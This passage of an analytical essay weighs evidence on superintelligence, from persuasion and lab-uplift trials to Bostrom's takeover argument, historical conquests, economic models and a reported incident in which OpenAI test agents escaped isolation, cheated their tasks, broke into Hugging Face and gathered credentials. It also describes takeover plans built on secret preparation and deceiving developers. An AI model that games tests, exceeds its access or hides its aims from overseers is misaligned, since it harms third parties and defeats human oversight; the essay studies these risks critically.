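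In their essay, they make a testable prediction that AI will not be able to do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human or AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

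| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more factual claims but weren't significantly more persuasive.

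The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. In Bostrom's terms, the advantage came from speed rather than quality. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

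Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The shift produced by a conversation with AI had fallen from 12.9 points immediately afterward to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

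These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. They had already objected to such tests in their essay, arguing that people risk nothing by stating a new opinion and often give to charity anyway. Nobody has shown that AI is better than an experienced fraudster at persuading people to hand over their savings. But the experiments count against the broader idea that human persuaders are already near the limit of what conversation can achieve, since the AI did better simply by writing more.

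As for power, the AI had to rely on the researchers to get it a quarter of an hour of someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A political campaign with a large mailing list could use a persuasive model without changing much else about how the campaign works. An AI agent acting alone would first need access to the places where people talk, and account requirements and identity checks partly restrict that access.

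### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading AI models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models help people with almost no laboratory experience do laboratory work. The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, a process that worries biosecurity specialists. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and no one taught the participants any biology.

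The main outcome was success at the three central tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With only nine successes, even a doubling of the odds would probably have gone undetected. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or increasing it more than two and a half times.

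Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (69%, against 55% of the others), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

The trial also suggests why models that scored well on tests did not help participants more. The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked them to select DNA fragments, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

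This is also one of the few studies that come close to giving a useful upper bound on the effect of AI. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, and that the true figure was unlikely to be above 2.6. But this bound applies to the models of summer 2025, so it quickly went out of date, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst case.

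The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the participants had access to the knowledge but were held back by their limited manual skill. It is much weaker evidence about the reply to that view, because the models could only give advice and, as the researchers note, the trial didn't cover tools that automate laboratory work. The researchers also provided the equipment and materials, which a person working alone would have to find.

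### Software

The first careful trial of AI in programming was discouraging, even though programming ought to be an easier case than biology, since a program is text and a computer can run it immediately. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

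The tools improved a great deal after that. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study of programmers' output by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how both figures could be right. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding had taken up a little over a third of the work and become 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. The calculation is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

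If adoption sets the pace over the next few years, the gap between code and releases should stay wide until companies reorganise how they review and test software, but it should narrow sooner if agents can do the reviewing and testing themselves. Genewein and colleagues cite the porting of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks, which suggests that agents can already handle some large jobs nearly from start to finish. More releases would not necessarily lead to more downloads, because writing ten times as many programs does not create more people who want to use them.

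### Models that developers have already replaced

The last session of the biology trial was in August 2025, a month after the best model had scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4. By October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study used even older systems. The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, but newer models have appeared since then too. A trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish will nearly always cover a model that its developer has since replaced, so the measured effects probably lag behind what current models can do.

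None of these systems is close to DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. The Riemann proof is a remarkable result in one field, and a mathematician chose the approach. In the other studies, the obstacles were novices' limited hands-on skill, the difficulty of getting people's attention, and the work around coding. A superintelligence that could only give advice would presumably face the same obstacles. One that could run a laboratory, send messages from its own accounts and manage a whole software project might avoid many of them, but none of the studies tested a system with that much freedom.

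## How superintelligence could do very large harm

A superintelligence that was free to act in the world could do great harm if people directed it to harmful ends, or if it was misaligned and acted against people on its own. The arguments for this rest on scenarios, comparisons with past wars and conquests, and recent incidents with much weaker systems.

### People who direct it to harmful ends

A superintelligence that follows instructions is dangerous if the wrong person controls it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to speed up military research so much that a century of progress takes less than a decade. The results might include far larger nuclear arsenals, lethal drones the size of mosquitoes, and biological weapons cheap enough for terrorists. Aschenbrenner thinks the main limit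 on North Korea's existing biological weapons programme may be its small number of top scientists, a limit that a stolen copy of a superintelligence would remove.

This assumes that expertise is the bottleneck. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed despite having plenty of information, largely because they lacked practical skill. A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so better ideas might help it more. Aschenbrenner expects new defences too, but he points out that a given amount of destruction has become steadily cheaper throughout history. Cheaper destruction hasn't always led to more of it, however. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

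He also worries about permanent dictatorship. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order or stage a coup. A leader with robot soldiers that always obeyed, and AI that checked every citizen for signs of dissent, would have much less to fear. (The system's creators might also try to seize power, which is part of the question of who would gain from it.)

### Bostrom's takeover argument

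The best-known argument that a misaligned system could take control by itself comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He lists the six groups of tasks that matter most to a system starting with little more than a computer and some people to talk to. He says a system has a "cognitive superpower" for each group at which it is far better than people.

| Superpower | How it would help a takeover |
|---|---|
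| Intelligence amplification | The system makes itself more capable |
| Strategising | It plans for distant goals and overcomes opposition |
| Social manipulation | It recruits helpers and persuades its keepers to release it |
| Hacking | It takes over computers, money and equipment |
| Technology research | It invents weapons, surveillance and new ways to make things |
| Economic productivity | It earns money to buy whatever it can't take |

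The system doesn't need all six superpowers at the start. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide in the reading-group series, notes that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, programmers improve the system until it is better at AI research than they are, and then it improves itself and acquires the remaining superpowers. It prepares in secret and cooperates with its developers, because they would shut it down if they knew its plans. It acts openly once nobody can stop it.

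*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks Bostrom's argument into its premises. The argument depends on quite a few of them, and some have much better support than others.

Bostrom's scenario requires self-improvement to produce very large gains in a short time. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was progress about 1.9 times as fast as before, far less than the scenario requires. The gains also have to spread from AI research to the other five superpowers. A system can practise hacking on copies of software, but to learn how people respond to it or how new materials behave, it needs data from the outside world, and collecting that data might expose the system.

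The system then needs a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He reasons that competing projects are often months or a few years apart, so the leader pulls away only if its takeoff is fast compared with that gap. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, a developer six months ahead has about three times as much as its nearest rival. If AI then speeds up the leader's progress tenfold, it makes five years of progress in the next six months, multiplying its effective computing power by 100,000, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began. The rival could then accelerate too, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happened.

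I think the least certain premise is that the system can turn its abilities into control of the physical world, but this premise is hard to avoid. The Karlsruhe map states a very strong version, in which the system has the "physical means" to control any resource on Earth. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a capable system isn't automatically powerful. It could hire or deceive people to do physical work, but the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it running employ millions of people today. An AI that killed those people before it could replace them would soon stop working.

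Bostrom's argument also relies on two claims about motives. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might care only about making paperclips. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system with harmful goals is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

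A system with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the world. But according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the restraints on people wouldn't apply to an AI. For example, few people would bet everything they own on a 50–50 chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. A machine that valued the millionth paperclip as much as the first would take the bet at any odds better than even.

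The argument has about six steps: fast self-improvement, gains that spread, a decisive lead, physical control, harmful goals, and a willingness to act on them. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have a chance of under 2%. These probabilities are invented, and a catastrophe could also happen another way, but the example shows how people who differ only moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion.

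### Foreseeing the outcome but not the method

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much more confident conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI but do not choose the goals it ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence would probably have strange goals, and it would use the Earth's matter and energy to pursue them. People would die because they were in the way, even if it had no hostility toward them. They also think humanity gets only one try, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

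People who argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity don't claim to know how it would win. We know that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, and we can expect to lose to a strong chess engine without knowing which moves will beat us. Bostrom makes a similar argument, but only for a system that has no equals and faces no effective safeguards.

The reasoning is sound within limits, and it answers critics who refuse to worry until somebody describes the exact weapon. But we can be confident about the ice and the chess engine because we have seen a great deal of ice melt and thousands of games played. Nobody has seen a contest between people and a superintelligence. Such a contest might also differ from chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because people and an AI might both do better by trading. The outcome of a chess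 game also depends on the starting position. Kaufman estimates that the best human players should still beat the best engine in a slow game if the engine starts without a knight. In a conflict with a new AI, people would also start with an advantage, because they would control nearly all of the resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a small advantage may be enough. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that groups of people have repeatedly come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, as the Spanish conquistadors did.

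### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. He had steel swords, guns and ships, but these didn't win the war by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove his army out of the city and killed hundreds of his men.

Cortés returned with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other states that hated Aztec rule, and they vastly outnumbered the Spaniards in the final siege of Tenochtitlan. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother had divided the empire. A European disease may have helped start that war by killing the previous ruler.

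Spanish technology was much less effective elsewhere. The Mapuche in southern Chile learned to fight cavalry, took up horses and kept most of their territory independent until the nineteenth century. People who cite Cortés as a precedent are picking one of the expeditions that succeeded.

Disease and local allies helped the Spanish conquests succeed, which weakens the claim that a small technical lead is enough, but the comparison still has some value. A superintelligence might also find allies among people with grievances, which is why Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of capabilities. It might release a disease on purpose, whereas the Spaniards carried theirs by accident and had no idea how it spread. The conquests suggest that a small group can topple a large state if it can exploit existing divisions. A united opponent is harder to beat, and Cortés's army could survive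 without the people it was fighting, while no AI yet has a force that could do the same.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the more recent case of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in behind prepared defences. By the figures in Situational Awareness, a US-led coalition of roughly equal size beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this one-sided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sights, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

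Technology mattered, but so did other things. The coalition spent about six months bringing in troops and supplies through Saudi ports, with little Iraqi interference. Its aircraft then bombed the Iraqi army for over five weeks before the ground attack began, and many Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered at the first opportunity. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as digging their tanks in badly and posting too few sentries. US Marines with much older tanks also had very low losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone.

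A two-year lead in AI becomes a twenty-year lead in weapons only if military technology advances ten times as fast, including the time it takes to test the weapons, build them and train people to use them. If AI speeds up only the thinking, Amdahl's law makes this impossible unless thinking takes up at least 90% of the process. If thinking takes up 80%, a two-year lead in AI gives at most a ten-year lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner would reply that robot factories could speed up production as well, though he admits that nobody knows what frictions might slow things down.

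A country can be hard to control even after its army is defeated. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. After the United States invaded in 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents who had far worse equipment than the army of 1991. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, which would have made any attack much riskier. The Gulf War therefore offers no evidence about whether a superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines and intercepting missiles, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could.

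### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had set tens of thousands of agents to work on separate tasks without the safeguards of its public products.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on work done for METR at OpenAI's offices, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up the work, and gave one another assignments. About 700 of them joined the attack.

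They were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the required way. They soon found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version didn't check methods, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

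Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They found no sign that the agents had altered any public models. Many agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, which probably helped, though Wijk and colleagues don't know why they ended.

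OpenAI was slower. On 27 June, its staff had traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the test didn't need to be stopped. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and only then began to contain it. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

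The incident is good evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents collected passwords and access to computers because these helped them pass a test, and some began to gather them for the group even when this didn't help with their own tasks. The incident also shows that agents can gain some power that nobody gave them, a possibility Narayanan and Kapoor play down in their argument.

It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's scenario. The agents tried to fool a scoring program but made little effort to hide from people over the long term. Some read the message board and refused to take part. OpenAI says that in later tests, its normal safeguards made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI calculated both figures itself, after it knew what to look for.

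Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that developers had seen six months earlier. She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring later models into it, and gradually gain control as the company hands over more of its work. She expected agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within about six months. Readers of her post asked how agents would get from controlling a company's computers to using physical force, and one thought that most of the obvious ways would not be available that soon. Cotra answers that governments and armies may by then depend on the same systems.

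Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly calls this a personal judgement and adds that the incident can't be used to estimate the rate of future catastrophes. "More than halfway" has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much remains.

A more capable system would be better at breaking in, and probably at recognising when it would get caught. It might also be harder to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

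### Why a stronger system might still trade

A system that could take everything from people might still choose not to. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, which in his example is zinc for making paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and each case he considers puts people in a weaker position than the last.

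| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | Impose sanctions | Trades | Punishing it costs people less than the theft would |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Move production to a rival's territory | Takes only part | It is patient, and the rival would take less |
| The AI has no rivals | Nothing | Taxes people | It is patient |
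| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Produce no more than they need | Pays in advance | It values the later delivery enough |

In the case without rivals, let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period from people who no longer bother to produce much, and T what it gets in each period by taxing them. A discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures its patience: it values a unit of zinc in the next period at δ units now. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). So the AI taxes if

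δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence taxes whenever δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so it steals. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't age and can keep backups. A patient superintelligence would rule like a self-interested autocrat who wants his subjects to stay productive. He concludes that training AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers recommend, could make a powerful system more destructive.

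In the last case, the AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. If people threaten to produce only enough for themselves, the AI's best option may be to pay them first, which it does if β ≥ I/E. Here β (beta) is the AI's discount factor between paying and delivery, E is the value of the trade, and I is what the AI would get by ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is impatient.

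Thompson writes that the AI's interest in human output puts "an upper bound on just how bad it will be for humans". This would supply a bound on harm that is otherwise missing, but it holds only while people are the best available source of what the AI wants. Suppose the AI could replace people, for a one-off cost of 200, with machines that yield 80 in each period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, replacement is worth 600 to the AI, more than the 400 it would get from taxing people. At δ = 0.5, replacement loses 40. So once replacement is possible, the AI's patience, which is Thompson's main reason for optimism, makes it more dangerous.

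Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at everything, its computing power may have more valuable uses than making zinc, so it gains by leaving that work to people. This is standard economics and correct, but it doesn't guarantee that what people produce is worth more than the land, energy and food they use. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their numbers fell because they cost too much to keep.

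The payment in advance has a similar weakness, because it depends on an AI that is strong enough to take everything but can't force people to work. Thompson does consider enslavement, and suggests that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for its slaves because healthy ones produce more. For an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them by accident, he suggests that people could pay it to be careful, but it isn't clear what they could offer it.

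### Whether rival systems would check one another

Thompson's rivals need not be kinder than the AI they compete with. Each has a reason to moderate its demands if people can take their factories to an AI that demands less. Rivals also undermine an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, because no system has a decisive advantage if others are about as strong. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that people could use AI systems with different training and tasks to check one another's work, and that these differences would make it hard for the systems to conspire.

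Thompson also cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that an AI may face the same problem with its own helpers. It would have to delegate the job of seizing the world's resources to other AIs, and it might not try if it couldn't be sure of controlling them.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence on both sides. The company used AI to detect the attack and reconstruct it in hours rather than days. It switched to an open-weight model when commercial models refused to examine the attackers' code because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from a criminal. But inside OpenAI, about 1,200 agents with separate tasks and no instructions to cooperate formed a team, and some risked their own results to help the others. Almost all of them were copies of one model, so the incident is stronger evidence about relying on many copies of the same system than about systems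 from competing developers.

Even real rivals may not protect those who are weaker than all of them. The European powers of the 1880s competed fiercely and still divided most of Africa among themselves by agreement. Ethiopia, a rare exception, used their rivalry to buy modern weapons from several of them, and it defeated an Italian army in 1896. Thompson himself lists collusion among AIs as one way people could lose their escape route. A war between superintelligences could also kill a great many people whom neither side was targeting.

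### Survival without control

In several of Thompson's cases, people survive but no longer decide anything important. They work, pay whatever the AI demands, and can't remove it. Bostrom would count some outcomes like these as existential catastrophes, since his definition covers anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, even without extinction. The Karlsruhe map defines the term more narrowly, as the extinction of human civilisation.

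A permanent dictatorship like the one Aschenbrenner describes could also do very large harm, even without a misaligned AI. Most of the harm in either case would not show up in a count of deaths, because the main loss is that later generations can't correct the mistake. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or other states defeated them. An AI that doesn't age and has no human soldiers would rule out the first two endings, and one with no rivals would rule out the third.

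People could lose control in this way without first being attacked. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an AI that spends decades earning trust while people come to depend on it for infrastructure, security and major decisions. By the time it acts openly, they can no longer resist. The same dependence could develop without any plan if each company or government department handed over a little more work because the AI did it better. In principle, people could reverse this at any point, but doing so would become harder every year as fewer of them remembered how to do the work.

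## How large the benefits could be

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, invent better machines and do most of the world's work. Estimates of these benefits come from expert forecasts and economic growth models, which calculate how output would change if machines took over more of the work.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

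Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine its marginal return. An air force that has more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He names five things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems that are too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Only the laws of physics are absolute, and given time, a clever enough system could get around some of the other limits. It might, for example, invent a test on cells that replaces a slower test on animals.

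Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that the same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many could have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of a bacterial immune system. People had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

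The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007, and researchers first used that system to cut DNA at chosen places in 2012. For most of those 25 years, biologists didn't know what the sequences did, and they couldn't have worked it out by cleverness alone. But the first good evidence came in 2005, when several groups compared the sequences with those of known viruses, and an AI could do that sort of work in minutes. The people who make discovery after discovery may also be the ones with the best laboratories.

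Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but he doubts that a hundred years of progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His estimate doesn't set an upper limit for superintelligence, though. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he gives no argument for AI stopping near the level of the best people. In a footnote on this point, Amodei writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than readers might imagine.

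### A new drug, step by step

A new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. Better thinking would shorten some of the steps much more than others.

| Step | What takes the time | What better thinking could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Mostly analysis | Cut it to days or less |
| Tests on cells | Cells take days or weeks to grow | Reduce the number of rounds, but not the length of each |
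| Tests on animals | Months or more | Replace some of them with better cell tests or simulations |
| Trials in people | Often years, and decades for long-term effects | Find stronger drugs, which need fewer patients |
| Approval | Paperwork and official review | Make the case clearer; the rest is up to the regulator |

In the fastest recent case, design took only two days. Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners settled on the design of their vaccine on 13 January. The first volunteer was injected in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of about 340, although AI might also have shortened the many years of earlier research on mRNA and related viruses that made the quick design possible. Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the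 mRNA vaccines in about two months, but his criticism is of procedure rather than a shortage of intelligence.

He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and statistics support this. Suppose half of patients survive a year without a new drug. If the drug raises this to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect the difference by the usual standards. If it raises survival to 80%, the trial needs fewer than 40 per group. Researchers can recruit 80 patients much sooner than 3,000, but they still have to wait a year to see who survives, however good the drug is.

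Trials of drugs against ageing could take decades. To shorten them, researchers would need an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts who will live longer, but they cannot be sure a sign is reliable until some patients have grown old. Amodei recognises this difficulty and hopes for better models of the body.

But Amodei's forecast is about progress across all of biology, not how long any one drug takes. Even if each drug took five years, medicine could advance much faster if laboratories tested ten times as many at once. That would require ten times the laboratories, money and volunteers, which would replace thinking as the bottleneck. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a century of technological progress in a decade, but lists drug development among the areas that would speed up less, because its experiments are slow and expensive.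 Mathematics and computer science would gain more. Amodei chose biology because success there would help people most, but it is also one of the harder fields to accelerate.

### Why growth models diverge

Economists have studied the same problem for the whole economy, and their models give answers that range from slightly faster growth to infinite income.

Growth accelerates in these models when AI replaces labour and its output buys more AI. In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns, because a tenth excavator is of little use to a crew with nine drivers. If machines can also drive, doubling the machines doubles the output. Suppose such an economy reinvests 20% of its output, each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. Reinvestment then adds 8% to the stock of machines each year, so after wear the stock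 grows by 3%. If research doubles the output from each dollar's worth of machines to 80 cents, growth rises to 11%. The extra output pays for more research, so growth keeps accelerating.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain why the acceleration might be very slow. They model the economy as tasks that complement one another, so the slowest tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no nurses can't treat many people.

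The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1/2. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and Z the output of all the others. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, the first term's share of the total equals s, the share of all costs that goes on the automated tasks. If AI makes those tasks infinitely productive, X becomes infinite and the first term disappears. What remains is 1 − s of the old 1/Y, so output has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This has the same form as Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast thinker.

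Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%, and infinite productivity in tasks that make up half of all costs would double it. For any σ below 1, infinite productivity in tasks that make up a share s of costs would multiply output by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

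| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour (σ), and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. History gives some support to a low value. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Even a modest change in σ has a large effect, though. In the bottom row of the table, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the gain from 20-fold to 8,000-fold.

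The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, although workers who lost their jobs to AI could move into them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models an economy in which they do. If machines take over 90% of tasks and all the workers move into the remaining 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, so output rises about tenfold even if one task can't substitute for another at all. This assumes that displaced workers can do whatever work remains. The gain is also a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to its old rate.

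### When no task needs a person

As s approaches 100%, the factor in the formula grows without limit, so in the long run it matters greatly whether a few tasks will always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if 5% of tasks always need people, the economy eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

Their simulations suggest that the difference could take a long time to appear. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. For about 75 years, the economy that will one day explode looks the same as the one that never will. If all machines improve as computers have, at 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth approaches 10% by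 2040, and income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. (As with Ord's singularities, the model would stop applying before then.)

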